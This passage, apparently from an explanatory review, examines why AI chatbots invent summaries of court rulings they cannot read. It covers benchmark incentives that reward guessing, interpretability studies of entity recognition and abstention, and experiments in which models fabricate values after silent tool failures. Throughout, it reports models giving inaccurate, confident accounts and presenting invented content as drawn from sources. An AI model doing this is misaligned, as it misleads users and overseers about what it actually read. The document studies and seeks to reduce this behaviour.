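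The researchers then told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess. It answered nearly everything. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's under the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7 percent. The instruction added almost ten wrong answers for every extra right one, but the result counts as an improvement when models are scored on accuracy.

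Developers do test for invented facts. OpenAI published SimpleQA, and Anthropic has reported a "net score" that deducts a point for each wrong answer. But Kalai and colleagues argue that other tests outweigh these. In June 2025 they examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They add that one test can fix chatbots' overuse of "Certainly" because dropping the word doesn't lower scores elsewhere, whereas abstaining loses marks on almost every other test.

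This shows that the incentive existed, at least in mid-2025, but not how strongly developers responded to it. The paper documents no case in which a company rejected a more cautious model for its lower accuracy, even though three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though o4-mini scored higher on SimpleQA.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive either. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. One such failure is a link to a judgment that won't open.

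### Summaries have no answer key

Graders don't mark a free-text summary quite as they mark a short factual question. If any falsehood makes a reply an error, as Kalai and colleagues assume, training would hardly ever reward a guessed summary, and there would be almost no incentive to invent one. The incentive explanation therefore covers summaries only if graders give credit for replies that are partly right or merely look right.

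WildBench, the one benchmark of the ten that gave partial credit, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from these instructions that "I don't know" may score below an answer with invented content. They don't report a test of this, and a grader might count a request for the missing text as helpful. But a case summary that guesses the usual version of every element may get half of them right, and a grader could easily rate it as fair.

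Human raters can create a similar incentive. In one common method, raters compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} ,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Developers then tune the chatbot towards replies with high scores. Suppose that raters see an orderly invented summary beside an admission that the file was blank, and that 70 percent prefer the summary because it looks complete and they don't look up the case. The fitted scores will then differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ in favour of the invention, and further training will make inventions more likely.

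Mohsin and colleagues argue that models trained this way learn to maximise the appearance of confidence and fluency rather than accuracy, because that appearance tends to go with high reward. Automatic graders can also reward appearance over accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite findings that language models used as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics, where the right answer is easy to specify.

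Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can recognise many of those without research. To catch an invented holding in an obscure case, they would have to find and read the judgment, so preference training probably helps less there.

### Why training in refusal does not help

Chatbots decline many requests, but developers train them to do so for reasons other than missing information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *AbstentionBench* that research on when models should comply has mostly dealt with refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. A typical training example might show a polite refusal to a request for help with a weapon. From many such examples, a model learns which subjects and purposes call for a refusal, and a request to summarise a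 judgment in a contract dispute involves none of them.

Refusal training may even make a model less likely to abstain when it can't read a ruling. To keep a chatbot from turning away ordinary users, developers must also train it on harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and a request for a case summary resembles those. The request can be worded identically whether or not the file loaded, so the model has to check whether the ruling is in its context, which examples about harm don't train it to do.

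### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask for a personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training or leave the user's intention unclear. Questions with "underspecified context", which lack information needed for an answer, are the closest to a request about an unread ruling. The researchers made many of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. None of them involves a failed attempt to load a judgment. A mathematics problem without its numbers may also be easier to recognise as incomplete than a request that names a plausible case.

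The main measure is *abstention recall*, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. A reply counts as abstaining if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing, even if it also gives a partial answer. A small language model judged the replies and was right on 88 percent of a hand-labelled sample. The researchers also checked for needless abstention, but found little and concentrated on recall.

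Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger models did no better on average. Among Meta's Llama models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Tuning models for reasoning made them worse at abstaining. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics and programming. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24 percent on average, even on mathematics and science questions. The models often invented the missing context, and some gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their working. Allowing s1.1 more working improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. *Answering the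 Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models fail to say a problem is unsolvable even when they have internal signs that it is.

This comparison is only indirect evidence about rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from other models. The Tülu 3 models allow a better test because their developers published a version from each stage of post-training. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could verify, and abstention fell, as expected under the incentive explanation. An earlier stage trained the models on preferences between replies and generally improved abstention, which is evidence that preference training doesn't always favour confident answers.

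For questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example replies and its answers are not yet scored. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few prompts with missing context. If they are right, answering without the needed context, the behaviour closest to summarising an unread ruling, may come less from a reward for guessing than from too few examples of the right reply. A developer would then need to add prompts with blank files and dead links to the training data, as well as change the scoring.

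The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with the leading models of 2026.

### Tests that deduct points for errors

More recently, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions, and its questions cover law, health, business and other fields. Because models answer from memory, the test is closer to asking about a ruling by name than to uploading a blank file.

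The benchmark's net score runs from −100 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore cancels out one right answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those where it abstained or answered in part.

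In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57 percent, but *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (bb.lv, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 86 percent. It was therefore wrong on about 37 percent of all questions, which gave it a net score of 20. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26.

Current models do much better. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, so its net score implies that it was wrong on about 22 percent of questions. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11 percent imply that it was right on about 59 percent of questions and wrong on about 5 percent. Carbon came first despite its lower accuracy because it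 abstained on most of the questions it would have got wrong.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13. The questions haven't become easier, since Artificial Analysis removed those that most models could answer. Carbon probably scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro mostly because it makes fewer wrong guesses, not because it knows more, since its accuracy is close to the 56 percent that Gemini 3 Pro already had in the April listing. Developers can evidently train strong models to abstain, as the incentive explanation requires, but the scores can't show whether the new benchmark prompted them to do so.

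Penalties may also make models decline questions they could have answered. A low hallucination rate is a poor goal on its own, because a model that declines everything has a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was far from the top in accuracy. The net score partly guards against this, because declining everything also earns zero points. But its threshold is fixed at 50 percent, which is too low for legal advice and too high for low-stakes uses such as a pub quiz.

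Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that the same model can guess when the penalty for errors is small and abstain when it is large. They tested this on four models with the SimpleQA questions. They also added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

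| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, while one who used the stated penalty would adopt it for all four. Stating the rule was not enough to make the models cautious. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines stated scoring rules in openly available models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Someone who uploads a judgment is unlikely to ask for a summary only if the model is 95 percent sure.

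At least one benchmark for long legal documents now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis runs this benchmark, a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice. Graders compare each piece of work with the source documents. The rule removes the partial credit that a model could otherwise earn by inventing a summary. But a model that only reported a missing document would presumably get no credit either, so inventing a summary would score no worse. Reporting the missing document would score higher only if graders gave that reply some credit or deducted points for the invention.

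## How recognising a case name can suppress "I don't know"

Scoring may explain why training favours guesses, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of that in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, and concluded that as a chatbot it declines to answer by default and answers when it recognises the subject of a question. If it recognises a name but hasn't learned the relevant facts, that recognition can suppress the "I don't know", and the model guesses. Their examples are athletes and researchers, so applying the account to court rulings is an inference.

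### Features and interventions

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token it processes. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually plays a part in many unrelated tasks, so researchers train a second network to break the list down into *features*, patterns that often correspond to one recognisable concept. They label a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active.

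When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Texas became active although the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. To see how features affect one another, the researchers built a simplified copy of the model with 30 million features and traced the connections between those features for one prompt at a time. The copy is imperfect, so each connection is only a hypothesis about Haiku. They tested these hypotheses with *interventions*, raising or lowering a feature in Haiku itself and observing what changed. When they lowered the Texas features and raised those for California, Haiku's output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

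### The "can't answer" features

The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers call such replies refusals, but this one was an abstention.

Features related to sports made the name of a sport more likely as the first word of this reply, but what the researchers call "can't answer" features made an apology more likely and had the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features are active when Claude questions a premise or says it has too little information. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant had activated them, so they appear to be active by default, which Anthropic calls counter-intuitive in its plain-language summary. "Unknown name" features strengthened them further.

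When Haiku was asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

The same process can go wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, it answered that it could not confidently name any. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. Apparently Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress "I don't know".

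The interventions mostly supported this account:

| Question | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Lower "known answer" features | Haiku sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Raise "unknown name" features | Not enough to make Haiku abstain |
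| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Raise "known answer" features | Haiku invents an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Lower "known answer" and "known entity" features substantially | Haiku eventually abstains |

The third result was unexpected, and the researchers had to change the features by amounts that were large relative to their normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

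In this account, recognition affects whether the model answers, not what it invents. Once the apology is suppressed, Haiku gives a plausible answer, such as a famous deep learning paper for a deep learning researcher. *HACK* (2025) tested a different intervention, pushing a model's activations towards those that accompany true answers. This restored many correct answers when the model had learned the fact, but far fewer when it hadn't. A ruling that the model can't read and never learned about resembles the second situation, so the details have to come from what is usual in similar court cases.

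### Where the finding came from

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) first linked recognition to abstention in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

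Their method represents the activations $x$ at one token as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j .$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the space of activations, and $a_j$ is how active the feature is. Most of the $a_j$ are zero. For each feature, the researchers compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of entity. In the smaller Gemma model, the best "unknown entity" feature was active on names such as "Michael Joordan" and on the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

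*Steering* with a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, so that $x$ becomes $x+\alpha d_j$. The smaller Gemma model normally abstained on some of a set of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the "unknown entity" feature made it abstain on nearly all 100, while steering with the "known entity" feature made it abstain slightly less often than normal. Abstention fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's parameters so that no part of it could write along the "unknown entity" direction. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

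Steering also affected recall. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, move facts about an entity from its name to the place where the model writes its answer. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown entity" feature reduced their attention even to known names. The feature may therefore affect both whether the model declines to answer and how well it retrieves facts.

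### Replications and a challenge

Later studies have also found the recognition signal. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. For a random pair of one known and one unknown entity, the feature ranks the two correctly about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also found directions linked to inventing facts about unknown entities, and steering with them changed the model's behaviour.

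*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports the strongest steering result, using questions in Polish. Gemma-4-12B normally abstained on 24 percent of questions about well-known athletes and 73 percent of questions about obscure or invented ones. Brzezinka calculated a "familiarity" direction from the difference between the two groups' average activations. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" made the model abstain on every question about the well-known athletes. Pushing them towards "familiar" stopped it abstaining on the others, and it fluently invented biographies. Random changes of the same size only garbled the output. The experiment covered only 42 athletes in each category (well-known, obscure and invented), and Brzezinka cautions that it doesn't show that the model's abstentions normally depend on this direction.

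The main weakness of steering as evidence is that a large enough push can change a reply through a part of the network that ordinary prompts never engage in that way. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on Ferrando and colleagues' features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model. Steering as in the original study raised abstention from 33 to 79 percent on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then changed the "unknown entity" feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high value within its normal range raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Pushing it far beyond that range raised abstention by 12 points.

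They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. Without intervention, the model abstained about 28 points more often on the unknown entities. Copying the value reproduced only 12 percent of that difference, again within the range of chance. A normal-sized change to a different direction, the one for refusing instructions, raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects.

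The result is stronger evidence against these single features than against recognition in general. Che and Li repeated the copying with a direction based on the average difference between known and unknown entities, much like Brzezinka's. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it from unknown entities to known ones reproduced 89 percent of the difference in abstention. Copying it from known entities to unknown ones removed only 7 percent, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma the figures were 27 and 61 percent. Familiarity seems to influence abstention, but through several mechanisms that vary between models.

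Vicentino's results also suggest caution. Steering with the single best feature did not change how well Qwen3.6-27B's abstentions matched its knowledge. Removing 200 features at once raised wrong answers on questions about known entities from 62 to 77 percent and reduced right answers from 8 percent to zero.

### What might make a case name look familiar

Nobody appears to have traced how these features respond to the names of court cases. If the account also applies to case names, a model could recognise parts of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, because China Southern is a large, real airline and both the name and the citation have the standard form. Recognising these parts could suppress "can't answer" features even though the case doesn't exist. Government parties may have a similar effect, since "United States v." begins the names of many real cases.

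Common surnames are probably a weaker trigger. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma about a nonexistent basketball player called Wilson Brown, it abstained, although both names are common. It invented an answer only after they steered it with the "known entity" feature. The response to *20 Angry Men*, one word away from a famous title, also suggests that models can react to a whole name and not just its parts. A famous company is more like Karpathy, whom Haiku seems to have recognised without having the fact it needed. If the comparison holds, an invented lawsuit against a major airline should prompt more fabricated summaries than one between two private individuals. Researchers could test this by changing only the parties in a set of invented citations.

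*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), a small study by employees of the company Alomana, provides the nearest existing evidence. Gemma 2 2B abstained on 40 percent of questions about obviously invented names, such as the capital of "Karvistan", but on only 13 percent of questions built around plausible dates, numbers or institutions, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora". This resembles Willison's finding that ChatGPT declined to summarise pages at absurd web addresses but summarised one at a plausible address. However, the Gemma study had only 30 questions in each group, and the groups differed in subject as well as plausibility.

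The kind of subject may affect whether a model abstains, even when it doesn't recognise the name. In Brzezinka's larger set of questions, Gemma-4-12B abstained in 52 to 64 percent of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3 percent of its answers about real cities. Brzezinka attributes the gap to a learned caution about biographies. A model with that kind of caution might still summarise an obscure ruling, because the caution doesn't extend to court decisions.

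A model that detects an unfamiliar name may still fail to say "I don't know". Galeone and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Gemma 2 2B's activations, and it separated invented entities from real ones perfectly. The model still made up answers about roughly 70 percent of the invented ones. The direction in the activations that best identified a fake name was almost at right angles to the direction that made the model abstain, so recognising a fake name had little influence on the reply.

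In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to spot invented names, dates and citations from a model's activations as it writes. Some of the training questions were about landmark court cases. Given one invented and one genuine detail from long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simplest classifier correctly picked out the invented one 87 percent of the time. That figure covers many subjects, not just law. The study didn't examine "can't answer" features, but it suggests that signs of invention can remain in the activations after the model has started to answer.

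Better recognition of case names would not fully stop models from inventing summaries of rulings they cannot read. "Known answer" features reflect what a model learned in training, but a summary of an uploaded judgment has to come from the text in the context. If the file is blank but named *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model may correctly recognise the case and answer from memory. The facts may be right, but the user will think they came from the file.

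### A default of abstaining in a system rewarded for guessing

Kalai and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues both trace hallucination to a pretraining objective that encourages plausible guesses. Abstaining by default, which seems hard to reconcile with that objective, is a behaviour of the chatbot that post-training produces. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

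The accounts emphasise different aspects of post-training. Kalai and colleagues stress tests that penalise abstention, while Lindsey and colleagues say that fine-tuning teaches the assistant not to guess. Developers can teach a model not to guess and still use tests that penalise abstention. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, training examples that encouraged abstention improved the model's factuality scores.

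However, not every chatbot has such a default. Brzezinka found no abstentions in 1,600 answers each from Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, even though a quarter of the answers concerned invented people and places. Classifiers could still use these models' activations to tell real entities from invented ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) likewise reports that, when asked about little-known names, some models often abstain while others always produce a confident biography. Recognition can't suppress abstention in models that never abstain, so the account based on Haiku doesn't explain their inventions.

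The two explanations fit together if post-training determines how strong the default is and how much recognition it takes to override it. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in Gemma's base model, yet steering with them changed abstention in the chat version. This suggests that post-training connected abstention to an existing recognition signal. Scoring could weaken that connection if it favours guesses, or strengthen it if it penalises wrong answers. To test this, researchers would have to trace the features through successive stages of post-training, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for abstention in the Tülu 3 models.

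## When the system does not tell the model that the ruling failed to load

A chatbot's software can fail to fetch a web page or convert a file without producing an error message. Some researchers argue that a model usually reports a clear error when it receives one, so many fabricated summaries begin with these silent failures. The experiments behind this view used failed tools and web pages, not requests to summarise court rulings.

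### Why rulings are hard to reach

US court opinions are in the public domain, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that no single free service holds them all. PACER, the federal courts' official records system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free but incomplete, especially for obscure decisions that lawyers cite by a Westlaw number, such as 2019 WL 1396975. Canadian rulings are easier to find because the non-profit database CanLII offers free judgments from all the country's courts and is largely complete from 2001 onwards.

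A chatbot connected to CourtListener will therefore still miss some rulings. Liu and colleagues had AI agents, meaning models that call tools over several steps, check the citations in legal briefs. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9 percent had no usable text or no page numbers. The figure combines the two problems, so it doesn't show how many opinions were blank. CourtListener also returned no result for 132 correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. A gap in a database can thus cause the opposite mistake, in which a chatbot calls a real ruling fake.

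Some court websites restrict automated readers. The National Archives' *Terms of use* for Find Case Law, the official UK website for judgments, bar search engines from indexing the documents. A chatbot may still be able to open a link to a judgment there, but an ordinary web search is unlikely to find it. The National Archives may also block internet addresses that send too many requests. Privacy is one reason for caution about automated copying, and the Council of Europe lists it among the risks of reusing judgments published online. Some judgments are also missing from Find Case Law, which the National Archives warns is incomplete, and many lower-court decisions never reach a public website.

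An uploaded file can also fail to load. A scanned judgment is a set of pictures, and software can extract words from it only if the file has a text layer or a character-recognition program creates one. Otherwise, the extraction step may return no text without reporting an error. Some chatbots instead show the model an image of each page, but models sometimes describe images they never received.

Most of these obstacles can lead to either a signalled or an unsignalled failure:

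| Obstacle | What the model may receive | Is the failure signalled? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription database | An "access denied" error, or a login page in place of the ruling | Only with the error |
| Website that blocks automated readers | An error, or a page that asks visitors to prove they are human | Only with the error |
| Decision missing from the website or database | A "not found" error, an empty list of results, or the site's home page | Only with the error |
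| Scan without a text layer | An empty string | Often not |
| Faulty text layer | Garbled characters | Usually not |
| Preview, length limit or faulty conversion | A fragment of the ruling | Usually not |

A subscription would remove some of these obstacles, though legal research tools with access to large databases still make mistakes.

### When a web page loads but the ruling doesn't

Web servers attach a status code to every reply. 404 means the server found no such page, 403 means it refuses access, and 200 means the request succeeded. Software that checks only the code will treat any 200 reply as the requested page.

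*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often websites return status 200, the code for a successful request, without the page's main content. In October 2026, Zhang requested 7,293 pages with a simple program that downloads a page without running its scripts. About 60 percent of the requests returned status 200, and 20.9 percent of those replies were automatically labeled as lacking the main content. A reviewed sample suggested that the labels somewhat overstate the problem. The pages came from websites of varying popularity, from lists that sites publish for AI systems, and from the sources cited in a question-answering dataset, so the rate for court websites could be quite different.

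On the ordinary websites, the most common problem was a "shell", meaning a frame of menus and headings whose main text appears only after a script runs. Other replies contained a check for robots, a notice refusing access, or a home page in place of the document. A full browser can run the scripts, but it took about twelve times as long per page and didn't always get the content. It can also hide a failure, because 43.5 percent of the pages that openly refused the simple program returned status 200 to the browser, and that status doesn't guarantee that the content was there.

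Only 21 of the 4,560 replies with status 200 in Zhang's data were cookie notices, but they make the problem easy to follow. Suppose a user asks for a summary of *Harlow v. Westmoor Rail*, an invented case, and pastes a link that contains the parties' names. The chatbot's software requests the page, and the court's server replies with status 200. The page contains only a cookie notice and loads the judgment only after a visitor clicks "Accept". The software doesn't click, so it strips the layout code from the notice and adds the remaining text to the context as the result of a successful request.

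The model now has a request for a summary, two names that suggest a passenger or an employee suing a railway, a report of success, and a sentence about cookies. It could infer from that sentence that the judgment is missing, but the rest of the context looks like a normal request, which is usually answered with a summary. If the server had returned status 403 and the software had passed it on, the model would not have had to infer that access had failed.

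The software could catch many such pages itself. Zhang's best combination of simple checks flags a page if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects to the home page, or resembles what the site returns for a nonexistent address. It caught 79 percent of the pages without usable content and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the good ones. If 20 percent of pages with status 200 lack their content, the probability that a flagged page is one of them is roughly

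$$\frac{0.2\times0.79}{0.2\times0.79+0.8\times0.06}\approx0.77 ,$$

compared with about 0.05 for a page that passes the checks. A cookie notice is usually much shorter than 930 characters, so the software could tell the model that the judgment had probably not loaded.

Database searches can also fail without returning an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a people-search service that returned 28,417 results for the job title "vp" and none for "vice_president", with status 200, the code for success, both times. Twelve models given tasks that led to such failures detected the failure in 12 percent of cases, reported that nothing existed in 41 percent and invented a figure in 12 percent. Similarly, a real ruling could seem not to exist if a legal database doesn't recognise the court's abbreviation. All four researchers are affiliated with Monid, whose platform they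 used for the tests, so independent confirmation would be useful.

### The Verge article of May 2024

In May 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology news site The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to one of his own articles and asked for a summary. GPT-4o invented the entire summary. Willison (2024) explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge had barred ChatGPT's page reader from the whole site. It used robots.txt, a file that lists which automated readers may open which pages, though compliance is voluntary.

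When Willison ran his experiments in March 2023, ChatGPT had no way to open links. By the time of Patel's request it had a browsing tool, but the tool could not open the page, and ChatGPT again invented a summary. Willison argues that ChatGPT should have said clearly that it couldn't access the address. He doesn't report what the tool passed to the model, so it is unclear whether the model received an error and wrote a summary anyway or received nothing useful. The case is old, so it is weak evidence of how current versions of ChatGPT handle a blocked page.

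### What an error message changes

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) directly tested the effect of an error message. Each question in the benchmark asks for one exact value from a fictional company or public system, such as a bank account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. Because the records are fictional, the model can't know the answer from training. It has to call a tool to look it up, and the tool always returns something unusable.

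The benchmark has 1,024 items, with eight for each combination of 16 subject areas and eight types of failure. The tool's reply includes the status "error" for two types, a server error and a timeout, and "ok" for the other six. The main results cover 688 items. In the rest, the question asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model could truthfully reply that the tool didn't provide it.

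The researchers call a reply dishonest if it gives a value without any warning or blames a restriction that doesn't exist, such as a rule against disclosing account balances. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025. With a short prompt like one a company might use, which included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1 percent of replies were dishonest. Without that instruction, 10.2 percent were.

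The rate depended heavily on the type of failure. These are the results under the company-style prompt, with 86 items for each type:

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired data | OK | 18.6% |
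| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

This is good evidence that signalling matters, since the questions, the model and the prompt stayed the same while the tool's reply changed. But the average for the six unsignalled types is 18.8 percent, so the model usually did not fabricate an answer even when the status was "ok". The 45.3 percent also needs careful reading because Sethi and colleagues count repeating an unusable value as fabrication. "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts as much as an invented sum, although a user would see at once that something was wrong with the redacted reply.

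The closest match to a scan without a text layer is the result with no data, at 8.1 percent, and the closest to garbled text is the corrupted value, at 23.3 percent. The rates for rulings could well be higher, because a case name and the standard plan of a case summary help a model guess much more than anything it has about the balance of a fictional account. The rates could also be lower with newer models. Sethi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three other models, all of them small or openly available and none a leading model of 2026, and found the same effect of the company-style prompt.

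Developers often build agents with ready-made frameworks that include their own instructions to the model. Sethi and colleagues examined nine of these frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. CrewAI's instructions were the firmest in requiring a final answer, and 24.7 percent of replies given under them were dishonest.

The paper's remedy was to add an instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED". It had to choose "FAILED" if the tool had returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text or data of the wrong kind. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. Of the 688 replies, 92 changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way.

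Telling the model to check the tool's output was less effective. With this instruction added to the original prompt, 6.5 percent of replies were still dishonest, compared with 4.5 percent when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool's value. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. The status line supplies one, which fits the evidence that models were trained on too few examples of the right reply to a prompt with missing context.

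The status line also reduced dishonest replies under the instructions of three existing frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's instructions, the rate fell from 28.3 to 6.1 percent on the subjects set aside for this test. Software can also read the line, so a chatbot could use it to warn the user or try loading the file again.

Every item in the benchmark contains a failed result, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would score perfectly. The results therefore don't show how often the added instruction would make a model reject a judgment that had loaded properly. The labels also came from a larger model of the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one person checked only 30 of them.

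### When part of the data arrives

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer, more realistic tasks. Four agents, running on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, worked with actual files, databases and a local web server. The minimum number of tool calls per task ranged from two to seven. At a set point, the researchers introduced one of nine faults, such as a timeout, a locked database or a result with some data missing. Each task had a known answer and another route to it.

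Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents reached the right answer 19 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model. In 6 to 26 percent of runs, they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often and Llama 3.1 8B most often. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

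Agents fabricated most often when they received partial data, doing so in 38.3 percent of runs, compared with 15.3 percent when the system denied permission to open a file. In one example, an agent received half of a table, added it up, and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the full table gave $48,750. The 38.3 percent figure probably understates the risk, because in nearly a third of the partial-data runs the fault either never occurred or left the data unchanged.

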